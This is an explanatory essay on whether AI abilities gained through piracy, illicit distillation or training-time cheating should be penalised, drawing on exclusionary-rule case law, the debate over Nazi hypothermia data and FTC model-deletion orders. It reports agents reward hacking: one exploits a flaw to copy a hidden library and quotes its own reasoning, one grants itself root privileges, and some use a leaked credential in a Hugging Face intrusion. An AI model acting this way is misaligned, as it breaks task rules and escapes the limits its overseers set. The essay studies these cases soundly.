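# Does It Matter How an AI Acquired an Ability? Tainted Training, Law and Remedies

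## What it means for an AI to acquire an ability wrongly

An AI model's abilities, or capabilities, are the things it can do, such as write code or find a flaw in software. Nearly all of them come from training on text, another model's answers, or scored practice tasks. An ability is tainted if the developer or the model acquired it by breaking a law, a contract or the rules of a task. Criminal courts face a similar problem, known as the "fruit of the poisonous tree", when evidence is obtained illegally. With AI models, the problem has arisen through pirated data, copying from a rival's model, and cheating in training.

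Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022 and trained various language models on parts of that collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The judge held that the training was fair use, a permitted exception to US copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. It is unclear to what extent publicly released models were trained on the pirated books. The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two largest pirated collections.

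In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. The figures are Anthropic's own, though US security agencies made similar allegations in September 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk.

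A model can cheat in training without harming anyone outside the company that trains it. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described one such case involving an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a computer or a browser). The agent's training task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could feed inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment that held the library, used it to reach the original, and copied the original into its submission. The copy earned a positive reward, and training made the behaviour more frequent.

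### How an ability gets into the weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a stretch of text continues. Training sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which engineers cut an enormous body of text into fragments called tokens and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions the training software adjusts every weight, in the simplest version by this rule:

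new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is large when that probability was low. The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. Each adjustment is tiny, and a developer repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Pre-training is itself training, and much of what a model can do comes from it. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that legal scholars often took the term to mean a stage of data preparation before training.

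The rule also explains why deleting the data after training doesn't remove the ability. A book affects the model only through the slope at the moment of an update, and its effect then stays in the weights. A developer who later erases a pirated library therefore still has exactly the same model.

Some text survives in the weights almost word for word, which engineers call memorisation. The authors who sued Anthropic contended that each trained model kept compressed copies of their books, and the judge assumed this in his analysis. An ability is harder to locate. Anthropic valued the books for their good writing, but skill at clear narration comes from many books at once, so there is no single passage to find and cut out. The skill did not depend on the pirated copies, though they saved Anthropic money and effort. The judge observed that the company could have trained its models without any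 books by spending more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples and on further rounds of training.

Pretraining is expensive, so developers seldom repeat it. Instead, they fine-tune the resulting base model, which means training it further in shorter rounds on smaller, selected data sets. They save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Cooper and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one company releases a base model, another fine-tunes and re-releases it, and a third fine-tunes that version. Each later version is a derivative model, meaning one built from another model's weights or trained on its outputs. If the base model has a tainted ability, its derivatives may well have it too, even though their developers never used the tainted data.

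In reinforcement learning, the model has no text to imitate. It attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. If the grader checks only the result, a stolen solution can score as well as an honest one. This allows reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that kept circling a boat-racing course to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The agent that copied the hidden library did the same kind of thing with far more skill. In such a case there is no outside data set to erase, because the model trained on its own attempts. The weights retain both a skill at finding holes in a test setup and a readiness to use it.

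Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the method itself legitimate. In the campaigns Anthropic alleges, some prompts had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student worked solutions to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Claude's grading shapes the weights of a student trained this way, even if the student never trains on Claude's prose and a search of its training text would find no copied passages.

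### Whether use is wrong, and whether the model behaves worse

Discussions of tainted models tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether using an ability is wrong or unlawful because of how the developer or the model acquired it. The second is whether acquiring an ability wrongly makes the model behave worse, for instance by cheating more or ignoring limits. The answer to either question can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

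The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic had no entitlement to use pirated copies of books for its library, and an objector to the later settlement wanted Anthropic's models deleted as well. Even if the objector is right and the piracy makes every later use of a model trained on those copies wrong, that would not show that the model behaves badly. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work, and there is no obvious way for piracy to make a model behave worse. Anthropic also bought and scanned print copies of the same novels, and apart from scanning errors, a bought copy and a pirated one produce the same tokens and have the same effect on the model's weights. The objection is to how the model was made, so no test of its behaviour could confirm or refute it.

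The reverse case arose in OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI told one agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with root privileges (full control of the machine), gave itself root access and changed the time. It received a positive reward. This happened in OpenAI's own training environment, so no author or rival had an obvious claim, and it is hard to see what law a later user of the model would break. Yet the rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose over one training run, and OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's conduct in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's evidence is a retrospective review of the model's written reasoning and actions, which can show that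 the rate rose but not what would have happened without the reward.

The two cases differ in where the wrong took place. People pirated the books before training began, and the text bore no trace of the piracy. In the agent's case, training rewarded the rule-breaking itself.

Distillation against a rival's terms is harder to classify. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, such as those against help with biological weapons. But a safeguard is lost because the student model's developer did not train for it, and a licensed distiller who copied only coding answers could leave the same gap. The breach of contract may therefore predict harm without causing it.

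### Whose use is in question

The developer is the party most closely connected to the wrong. It chose the data or set the reward, it earns the revenue, and it holds the weights, so it can carry out almost any remedy. It may also have known about the wrong. According to the fair use order, the Anthropic cofounder who downloaded LibGen, the largest of the pirate libraries, knew that its copies were pirated.

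A company that builds on the model may not know how it acquired its abilities. Some of these companies send requests to a hosted model and never hold its weights, while others download the weights and fine-tune them. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download although the details of their training data were not public. A business could adopt such a model in good faith and have no way to check where its abilities came from. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a letter did not cause the wrong and could not discover it, but would also lose the use of the model if a court withdrew it.

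An agent can also come across tainted material while working, such as a leaked password or the answer key to the test it is taking. Using that material is a new act that its developer may not have foreseen. Agents sometimes note the problem in their written reasoning. Before submitting the stolen library, the agent in OpenAI's training run wrote, "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." During the Hugging Face intrusion, another agent called the use of a leaked credential "arguably unauthorized". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated that intrusion independently over six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

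Courts cannot fine an AI agent, so a person or company must be liable, and the law often makes liability depend on intent. At the workshop that Cooper and colleagues reported on, one participant suggested treating the AI system as an employee and its user as the employer, who is liable for the employee's wrongs regardless of the employer's own intent. Another participant pointed out that the doctrine still depends on the employee's intent, so courts would have to establish the model's intent instead of the user's.

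The answer need not be the same for everyone. A court could make a developer pay for what it took without restricting the public's use of the model.

### What anyone can do about it

The possible responses act on money, on access, on the data or on the weights. Roughly from mildest to most severe, they are:

- Do nothing, and let everyone use the model as before.
- Make the developer pay, either by compensating the people it wronged, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors (which has since drawn several appeals, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes), or by giving up its gains, a remedy called disgorgement.
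- Destroy the tainted data and keep the model, which prevents further copying from those files but leaves the ability where it was.
- Restrict the model's use by person, frequency, feature or purpose, options that Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list alongside complete shutdown.
- Apply unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it acts as if certain data had never been part of its training.
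- Retrain from scratch, which means training a new model without the tainted data and paying for pretraining again.
- Quarantine the weights, so that nobody can run, copy or train on them.
- Order model deletion, the destruction of a model because of how its developer made it.

Lawyers also call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement," which causes confusion because Reuel and colleagues use "model disgorgement" to mean technical methods that cancel the effect of problematic training data. Those methods can leave a working model behind.

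A remedy that acts on a model's weights has to reach every copy of them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reported that the weights of the models concerned were locked down by 23 July 2026, and on 25 July it also stopped training and running derivative models. On 29 July it shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that the first sweep had missed. OpenAI was searching its own systems for a model it had never released. But once the public has downloaded a model's weights, nobody has a complete list of the copies.

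## The rule against illegally obtained evidence, and whether it fits AI

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers had arrested the owners of a timber company, and while the owners were in custody, other officers searched the company's office without authority and took its papers. A judge ordered the government to return them, but prosecutors had already photographed them and used what they had learned to subpoena the originals. The US Supreme Court refused to allow this. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could not use such knowledge at all, since otherwise the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches would be only "a form of words".

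A developer that deletes a pirated library but keeps the model trained on it is in much the same position as prosecutors who return illegally seized papers but keep photographs of them. But the Court has spent a century limiting the rule against illegally obtained evidence, and how far a taint should spread from one model to the next depends mostly on those limits.

### The rule and its limits

The exclusionary rule keeps evidence out of a criminal trial if the police got it by violating the defendant's constitutional rights. The "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine extends the rule to other evidence the police found as a result. If officers search a house unlawfully and find the key to a locker containing drugs, prosecutors usually cannot use the key or the drugs.

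Holmes set a first limit in *Silverthorne* itself. He wrote that facts the police learn unlawfully do not become "sacred and inaccessible", and that the government may prove them if it also learns them from an independent source.

*Nardone v. United States* (1939) gave the doctrine its name and a procedure. Federal agents had tapped telephones in violation of a statute. Justice Felix Frankfurter held that defendants must first prove that the tapping was unlawful. The trial judge must then give them a chance to show that a substantial part of the prosecution's case came from the tapping, and the government can respond by proving that its evidence had an independent origin. Frankfurter added that the link between the wrong and the evidence can become so "attenuated" that the taint is gone.

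*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) is the standard example of attenuation. Narcotics agents broke into James Wah Toy's home in San Francisco without adequate grounds. Toy's answers led them to another man, who handed over heroin and named Toy and Wong Sun as his suppliers. The Court excluded Toy's answers and the heroin from the case against Toy. The agents had also arrested Wong Sun unlawfully, but the Court let prosecutors use a statement he made after going home and voluntarily returning several days later. It held that the test is whether the police exploited their misconduct to get the evidence or reached it by a sufficiently different route. Evidence is not tainted merely because the police would never have found it but for their misconduct.

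In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), an Iowa detective violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by persuading him to reveal where he had left a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area and had come within about two and a half miles of the body. The Court admitted the evidence because the search would have found the body anyway. The prosecution must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that such a discovery was inevitable.

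*Murray v. United States* (1988) tightened the test for an independent source. Federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales of marijuana, left, and applied for a search warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Court held that the bales could be admissible if the warrant was truly independent of the break-in. The warrant would not be independent if seeing the bales had prompted the agents to apply, or if they had used what they saw to persuade the magistrate. The Court sent the case back for a finding on whether the agents would have sought the warrant if they had never gone in.

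The rule also has a good-faith exception. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court admitted evidence that officers had found while reasonably relying on a judge's warrant that later proved invalid.

The rule's purpose explains these limits. Earlier opinions also cited the need to keep courts from being complicit in illegal conduct, but since the 1970s the Court has treated deterrence as the main purpose and weighed it against the loss of reliable evidence. Exclusion does not deter an officer who reasonably believes that a search is lawful. If the police would have found the body anyway, suppressing it leaves them worse off than if they had obeyed the law, and the Court thought that was more than deterrence required.

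Other countries treat unlawfully obtained evidence differently. English courts have generally admitted it since the nineteenth century, even when it was stolen, though judges may exclude it where it would make the trial unfair. But in 2005 the House of Lords held that evidence obtained by torture is never admissible. Australian courts weigh the misconduct against the seriousness of the crime. So a wrongful origin does not by itself require the American rule, and the gravity of the wrong can change whether the evidence is admitted.

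### Where the comparison fails

The exclusionary rule binds the state. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private parties had stolen from a man's office, because no government official had taken part in the theft. An AI company that pirates books is a private wrongdoer, so the constitutional rule does not apply to it.

The rule also keeps evidence out of a trial without destroying it. The police still know where the body was and may use that knowledge in other ways. Even within one trial, the rule can protect one defendant and not another. In *Wong Sun*, the heroin was inadmissible against Toy but admissible against Wong Sun, because its seizure had not violated his rights. A court that followed this pattern would forbid particular parties to use a model for particular purposes, but would not order anyone to delete the weights. People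 whose books the developer never took could not invoke the rule.

The two cases also differ in who benefits from exclusion. In a criminal trial, the person the police wronged is the defendant, so excluding the evidence spares them a second injury. The author of a pirated novel usually suffers no further harm when somebody asks a chatbot trained on it to improve a letter, though this is less true if the model's output competes with the novel.

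Courts also adopted the exclusionary rule because other ways of restraining the police had failed. Victims of unlawful searches rarely won damages, and prosecutors rarely charged officers. Copyright owners, by contrast, can sue and may recover large sums, as Anthropic's settlement shows. People whose personal data a company collected unlawfully may be more like the victims of unlawful searches, since each has suffered a small loss that is hard to price.

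The same weights in a language model serve many abilities, so nobody can remove one ability as cleanly as a judge can exclude one exhibit and hear the rest of the case. The comparison is still useful mostly for the questions it raises about causation, which courts have long had to answer in hard cases.

### Why the origin might matter

Deterrence is the reason the Supreme Court gives, and it carries over to companies better than to police officers, who do not personally pay when a court suppresses evidence. A company compares the gain from a wrong with the expected penalty. If the gain is G, the chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is L, the wrong does not pay when

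p × L > G

Suppose that piracy saves a developer $100 million and that the chance of detection is one in four. The penalty then has to exceed $400 million, the gain divided by the chance of detection, to deter piracy. Taking the model away is one way to raise the penalty, but a model's value has little to do with that figure. A flagship model may be worth many times as much, while one that the company has already replaced may be worth almost nothing. Lawsuits are slow enough that a model may be replaced before the ruling. Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and the ruling on them came in 2025. A court can set a fine to the right size, so if deterrence is the only aim, a fine is better wherever a court can collect it. The case for removing the ability is stronger against a developer that is beyond the reach of fines, or so rich that it treats them as a cost of business.

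A related idea is that nobody should profit from a wrong. The size of the wrongful gain depends on what the developer would have had otherwise, which is the comparison the Court made in *Nix*. If the developer could have bought the same books, its gain is the price it avoided plus the time it saved, not the whole value of the model. If it had no lawful way to get the data, as with confidential medical records that the patients would never have released, the entire ability may be a wrongful gain. The legal remedy of disgorgement raises the same question of proportion.

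The worry about complicity concerns the user more than the developer. Complicity means taking part in someone else's wrong, and nobody can now take part in a download that happened years ago. A user can still contribute to future downloads by paying a company that keeps taking data unlawfully, or can seem to approve of what the company did. Complicity therefore gives customers good reason to avoid a developer whose wrongdoing continues, but much less reason to avoid one that has stopped and paid compensation. It gives a person hardly any reason to avoid running a downloaded model at home without paying anyone.

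Respect for the person wronged does not depend on future effects. On this view, the author had a right to decide whether the developer could take the book, and a developer that keeps benefiting from the result over the author's objection ignores that right again. Of the four reasons, this is the hardest to satisfy with a fine paid to the state. But it has limits. A student who learns to write from pirated novels ought to pay for them, but few people think the student must stop writing. An author's right over a book does not ordinarily extend to every skill a reader gains from it. Living authors can also be asked what they want. Some would accept a late licence and others would want the model gone, so a rule that assumes either answer for all of them is not obviously respectful.

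However, much of the loss from withdrawing a model would fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that relies on it or a blind person who uses it to read documents. The usual reply is that nobody has a right to keep using stolen goods, and that a buyer in good faith often has to return a stolen painting. But the painting's owner gets it back, while deleting a model does nothing for the author unless the model was taking readers away from the book.

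A more general objection is that a harmless ability should be judged by its effects. A model that learned algebra from a pirated textbook can explain it to a pupil as well as one that learned from a bought copy. Origin can still matter on this view, because a policy of letting wrongdoers keep their models has effects too, including more piracy. The real disagreement appears when incentives no longer matter, for example when the developer has gone bankrupt, nobody can use its method of copying again, and the author loses no sales but objects. Someone who looks only at effects will let people use the model, while someone who cares about the author's right may hesitate.

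### The argument over Nazi hypothermia data

Medical researchers have argued about this for decades in a far graver case. At the Dachau concentration camp, Nazi doctors immersed prisoners in ice water to study how the body cools, and dozens died. Later researchers wanted the results because volunteers can safely be cooled by only a few degrees. In *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (1984), Kristine Moe found more than forty later research articles that drew on Nazi experiments, most of them about hypothermia. One scientist she interviewed, the Canadian physiologist John Hayward, used the Dachau cooling figures when testing survival suits. He did not want to use them, but said there were no others and that an ethical world would never produce any. Moe concluded that scientists should use the data only with regret and with open acknowledgement of how the Nazis got them, but that the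 horror should not stop some good from coming of them.

In *Nazi Science* (1990), the surgeon Robert Berger went back to the records and found an incomplete protocol, inconsistent reports and signs of fabrication by Sigmund Rascher, the doctor in charge. He concluded that the data could not save anyone, and that the ethical debate would probably never have begun if people had understood how poor the data were.

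That conclusion removes the dilemma only for bad data. If a model writes sound code, anyone can confirm this by checking the code, however the model was trained. Berger's point does apply where cheating in training produced the apparent ability. The OpenAI agent that copied a hidden library into its submission was rewarded for recreating the library, though it hadn't learned to do so. In such cases, someone should find out whether the model has the ability before asking whether people may use it.

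Berger's paper did not end the moral argument either, because other unethical studies have produced sound results. In an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, argued against publishing unethical research even when it is good. She wrote that refusing to publish it would deter such work, protect the principle that the research subject comes first, and show the public that scientists do not regard science as the highest measure of a civilisation. The last two arguments hold even if nobody is deterred. In 1988, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency had similarly barred data from Nazi experiments with phosgene, a poison gas, from an agency study after scientists protested.

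An obvious reply to Angell is that an editor's refusal to publish punishes the researcher, while a refusal to read what is already in print mainly punishes the patient. Similarly, denying a developer the revenue from a new model is like refusing to publish, but telling the public to stop using weights that millions of people already hold is closer to pulling books off the shelves.

Hayward's defence also conflicts with the evidence rule. He could justify using the data only because there was no lawful way to get them, whereas the court in *Nix* admitted the evidence because there was one. Both positions are reasonable, because they address different concerns. Where a lawful route was open, the wrong changed little, and it is fair to make the wrongdoer pay what that route would have cost. Where there was none, the whole ability came from the wrong, but the public also has the most to lose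 from giving it up. Pirated books are the first kind of case, since Anthropic could buy and scan print copies. That weakens both the argument that people must put up with the piracy for the sake of the ability and the argument that the ability is a product of the piracy.

The Dachau case can also mislead because the wrong was so severe. Many people who would refuse to cite the Dachau experiments see nothing wrong with quoting a leaked document. Copyright infringement is far less serious than torture, so an argument that relies on horror at the original act has little force when that act was downloading novels.

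### A proposal for models trained on other models

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose bringing the doctrine into US copyright law for one situation, which they call copyright laundering. A developer trains one model on books, filters its outputs to remove obvious copying, and trains a second model on what is left. The second model may draw heavily on the books without resembling any of them, and after a few rounds nobody outside the company can trace the connection. A copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, which is feasible when there are two texts to compare but harder after laundering.

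Their rule applies only after a court has found that the developer of the original model trained it by unauthorised copying that fair use does not excuse. The copyright owner must then make an initial case that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. A later model meets that test if its developer started from the first model's weights, distilled them or merged them with others, or if a material portion of its training data came from the first model's outputs. In a model with separable parts, the taint can attach to only some of them. A company that fine-tunes a lawfully trained model on its own licensed documents would ordinarily fall outside the rule.

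Once the owner has shown both things, a court would presume that the later model is tainted. At a minimum, its developer would have to produce evidence that it isn't. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to go further and make the developer prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, because only the developer has the training records. They point to a similar provision in US patent law, which can require a manufacturer to prove that it did not use a patented process.

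The developer could rebut the presumption in two ways:

- **Clean lineage.** It shows from records that the model had an independent and lawful training history. The records would include tamper-evident lists of every data set, the licences, and a chart of which checkpoint came from which.
- **Purged taint.** It retrains the model from scratch on lawful data, or uses unlearning and shows in independent audits that it worked. Statistical tests for whether a model saw a given text would count only as supporting evidence, because such tests are known to make errors.

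A developer that failed would not automatically lose its model. The court could disable the affected part, order royalties, or bar the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. It would order the model destroyed only in exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement.

The two ways of rebutting the presumption resemble the independent-source and attenuation limits. Inevitable discovery has no counterpart, so it would not help a developer to prove that it would have bought the books anyway, or that a model trained on bought copies would have been just as good. Good faith is not a defence either, although the proposal lets courts reduce damages for innocent infringers and choose a milder remedy.

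Mukherjee and Chang reject an earlier, more flexible test by the law professor Mark Lemley. Lemley warned that a strict version of the doctrine could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. He suggested considering the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily the infringement can be detected, and how much the final product contributes of its own. Mukherjee and Chang think nobody can apply these factors to a long chain of models, where many people make the decisions and software does much of the copying. They are probably right about the final product's own contribution, but they are less persuasive on state of mind, because emails and download logs often record what a developer knew about its data, as they did in Anthropic's case.

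They answer the objection that their rule would chill innovation by arguing that it would steer developers towards lawful data, just as licensed streaming replaced file-sharing after the courts shut down Napster. They answer the objection that it undermines fair use by pointing out that fair use still decides whether the first model is tainted. If it is, a good purpose for a later model would not remove the taint, and they accept that result in order to close the loophole.

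A more basic difficulty is that the rule may create a new right, although it is presented as a rule about evidence that does not. A presumption helps to prove a fact that matters under existing law, and US copyright law forbids copying expression but not being descended from a copy. If the presumed fact is that the later model contains or reproduces the author's expression, its developer ought to be able to win by showing that it doesn't, but neither route of rebuttal allows that. If the presumed fact is only that the model is descended from a copy, the rule makes descent itself a wrong. That might be good policy, but it would change the law, and Congress may be better placed to make that change.

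The trigger is also narrow. A settlement ends a case without a final judgment, so if a developer pays enough to settle, a court may never declare its model tainted. As Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, a judgment normally binds only the developer that lost and parties closely connected with it. Another company that built on the model could insist on litigating the issue again.

### Three models in a chain

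Suppose one company trains model A on pirated books, and a court finds the training unlawful. A second company trains model B on A's outputs and on text it has licensed. A third trains model C entirely on B's outputs. Both B and C write good narrative prose, and an author whose novels the first company pirated wants to stop both models.

**Independent source.** The licensed text may be an independent source of B's skill. Training a comparison model on that text alone would test this. If the comparison model writes as well as B, B's skill doesn't depend on A. If it writes noticeably worse, part of the skill came through A, even if most of B's data was licensed. *Murray* complicates the test if B's developer used A to decide which texts to license or to sort good passages from bad. In that case A shaped the licensed data too, and the comparison model has to be trained on texts chosen without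 A's help.

C's only source is B, so C's developer can rely only on B's defence. If the comparison model would have produced training data as good as B's, then C could have acquired the same skill from a clean teacher. If not, C's developer has no independent defence. It could add licensed text and retrain, but that would produce a different model.

**Inevitable discovery.** In *Nix* the volunteers were already searching. By analogy, B's developer would need to show that a lawful project was under way when it used A, for example by producing signed licences and a schedule that included the training run. Showing that somebody could have trained a clean model would not be enough, because almost every ability is inevitable in that sense. C's developer would have a harder time, because it would have to show that it would have found another suitable teacher at about the same time. Proof that it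 had already received an offer from a company with a clean model might be enough.

**Attenuation** depends on more than the number of steps from the original wrong, so C is not necessarily less tainted than B just because it stands further from the books. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how much time had passed, what had happened in between, and how flagrant the misconduct was. In *Wong Sun*, a man's free decision to return and speak broke the chain. The developers of B and C also made free decisions, but they chose to use the earlier model's outputs, which looks more like exploiting the wrong than interrupting it.

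A better measure of attenuation is how much of the particular ability would disappear if A were removed from the training history. A's share of the training text does not show this. If 30 per cent of B's training text came from A, it does not follow that each sentence B or C writes is 30 per cent tainted. B's sentences all come from the same weights, and A's outputs might have supplied nearly all of B's skill at dialogue and none of its knowledge of chemistry. A company that filters the outputs at every step may even be seeking distance from the books, which is the laundering that Mukherjee and Chang fear.

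**Good faith.** Suppose B's developer knew about the piracy, but C's developer bought B's outputs from a data supplier that promised in writing that they were lawful. Only C's developer can plead good faith, and its position is still weaker than that of the officers in *Leon*, because they relied on a judge and it relied on a seller with an interest in the sale. Copyright law generally holds people liable even for innocent copying, though innocence can reduce the damages. A sensible court would ask what C's developer could have checked, and would expect more of a large laboratory than of a small firm.

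Under the Mukherjee and Chang rule, B would carry the presumption if A's outputs formed a material portion of its data, and C would inherit it from B. B's developer used A, so it could not prove a clean lineage and would have to retrain B without A's outputs or show that unlearning had worked. If the comparison model wrote just as well as B, the limits in *Nix* and *Murray* would point towards letting B stay in use, but the proposed rule would still require a cure because it leaves out inevitable discovery.

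The burden of proof shifts to the developer because the developer holds the records, but that reason does not hold for C. C's developer has records of what it bought, but B's developer has the records that connect B to A, and may refuse to share them. C's developer then knows little more than the author does. It would be fairer to place the burden on whoever controls the missing records, and to let C's developer meet its own part of the burden by showing that it asked reasonable questions and kept the answers.

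### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026 a real dispute in biology raised the question of an independent source. No court has found any wrongdoing in it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system in viral DNA with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a long series of repeated DNA units. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

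In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that this matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) gives more of his account. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team typed in. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*,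 adds that the team had used the models regularly for three years. For Mestre, the question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with some guidance from his team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first point doesn't answer Mestre's complaint, because his team's work was unpublished. The other two, if true, rule out the two obvious ways the information could have reached Claude or the team. Mestre said he was stopping all use of Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). It is less clear how much people guided the search. Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that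 the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", as Bot Mutiny points out.

Anthropic scientists Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that people chose reverse transcriptases as the test case and Claude agents then surveyed them across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The session logs show Claude looking directly at the DNA and recognising that the repeats were unusual. The researchers link this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Bot Mutiny notes that the agents ran without human intervention in the first phase and then delivered written reports. The scientists directed the analysis in the second phase.

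In *Murray*, the agents who raided the warehouse found the bales while executing a lawful warrant, but the Court still wanted to know what had led them to apply for it. A similar question applies to what led Claude to this family. The logs are good evidence that Claude examined the sequences, and the internal signals suggest a general ability to notice repeats, which would not depend on anything from Copenhagen. Neither shows why this family stood out from the rest. A model that had seen discussions of the jumbotrons in training might pick out the same family and give the same reasons, and this would not appear in the logs because they begin only when the search does.

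The training records would be better evidence, and Anthropic holds them. An outside examiner could search them for the team's nickname and for its unpublished sequences and drafts, without showing the contents to anyone else. The examiner could also ask the model about "jumbotrons" in this sense. A correct answer would be hard to explain innocently if the team had never used the term in public, but a wrong answer would prove little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. The scientists' instructions, together with a record of what they had read or heard beforehand, would show how far people had narrowed the search.

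Based on what both sides have made public, Anthropic has the better case that Claude did not learn of the repeats from the Copenhagen team's chats, mainly because its denial is specific and Mestre has offered a suspicion without direct evidence. But Mestre could hardly have such evidence, which is the imbalance that troubles Mukherjee and Chang. Their presumption would not help him, though, because it applies only after a court has found infringement.

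Inevitable discovery is easier to argue here. Bot Mutiny reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many researchers already knew about these systems, and earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. So somebody would probably have published the repeats before long. But that might well have been the Copenhagen team, and in science the credit goes to whoever is first. It would be no consolation to Mestre that the discovery was inevitable if he was about to make it himself. Even if the information did leak, there would be little reason to forbid research on the enzyme. The fitting remedy would be to correct the record and share the credit. That is possible because a discovery is a single fact with an identifiable history, which can hardly be said of a model's skill at writing prose.

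### Where argument needs evidence

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that legal and moral reasoning can't establish. In the three-model chain, the result depends on whether a model trained without A would have been as good, and somebody has to train one to find out. Experiments are also needed to find out whether a teacher can pass on bad habits through outputs that look clean. If it can, descent matters for safety as well as for copyright, and filtering the text would not be enough. The second route of rebuttal depends on whether unlearning removes an ability or only hides it, which also has to be tested.

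The strength of deterrence is harder to measure because it depends on how many developers use tainted data without getting caught, and nobody can count them. Someone who thinks detection is rare should favour heavier penalties than someone who thinks most cases come to light, even if they agree on every principle.

People would still disagree if the evidence were better. An author who had never consented could object to a model's use even if tests showed that the model was safe, its developer had paid in full, and banning it would deter nobody. No experiment would show the author to be mistaken. Society has to decide how to weigh such an objection against the interests of the model's users. It may reasonably give more weight to a patient whose records a company stole than to a novelist whose book the company could have bought.

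## Regulators' orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models since 2019, mostly because the companies misled people about their data. These orders extend the remedy for misused data to the models trained on it. In one respect they are stricter than the rule excluding illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials, because they make no exception for an independent source or inevitable discovery.

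### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica sold voter profiling to political campaigns. In 2014 it paid for a Facebook survey app that collected the profiles of about 250,000 to 270,000 Americans and of 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, according to Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran the app, trained an algorithm on the participants' survey answers and "likes" to predict personality from likes alone, which let him score the friends, who had not answered any questions. After half the participants refused access, the company added a promise that the app would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but the app collected their Facebook user IDs.

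The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data, along with any algorithm or other product that had "originated, in whole or in part", from them. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to comply and thirty days to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. However, it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. Kogan and an affiliated company had earlier certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, yet Phillips found that others still held them.

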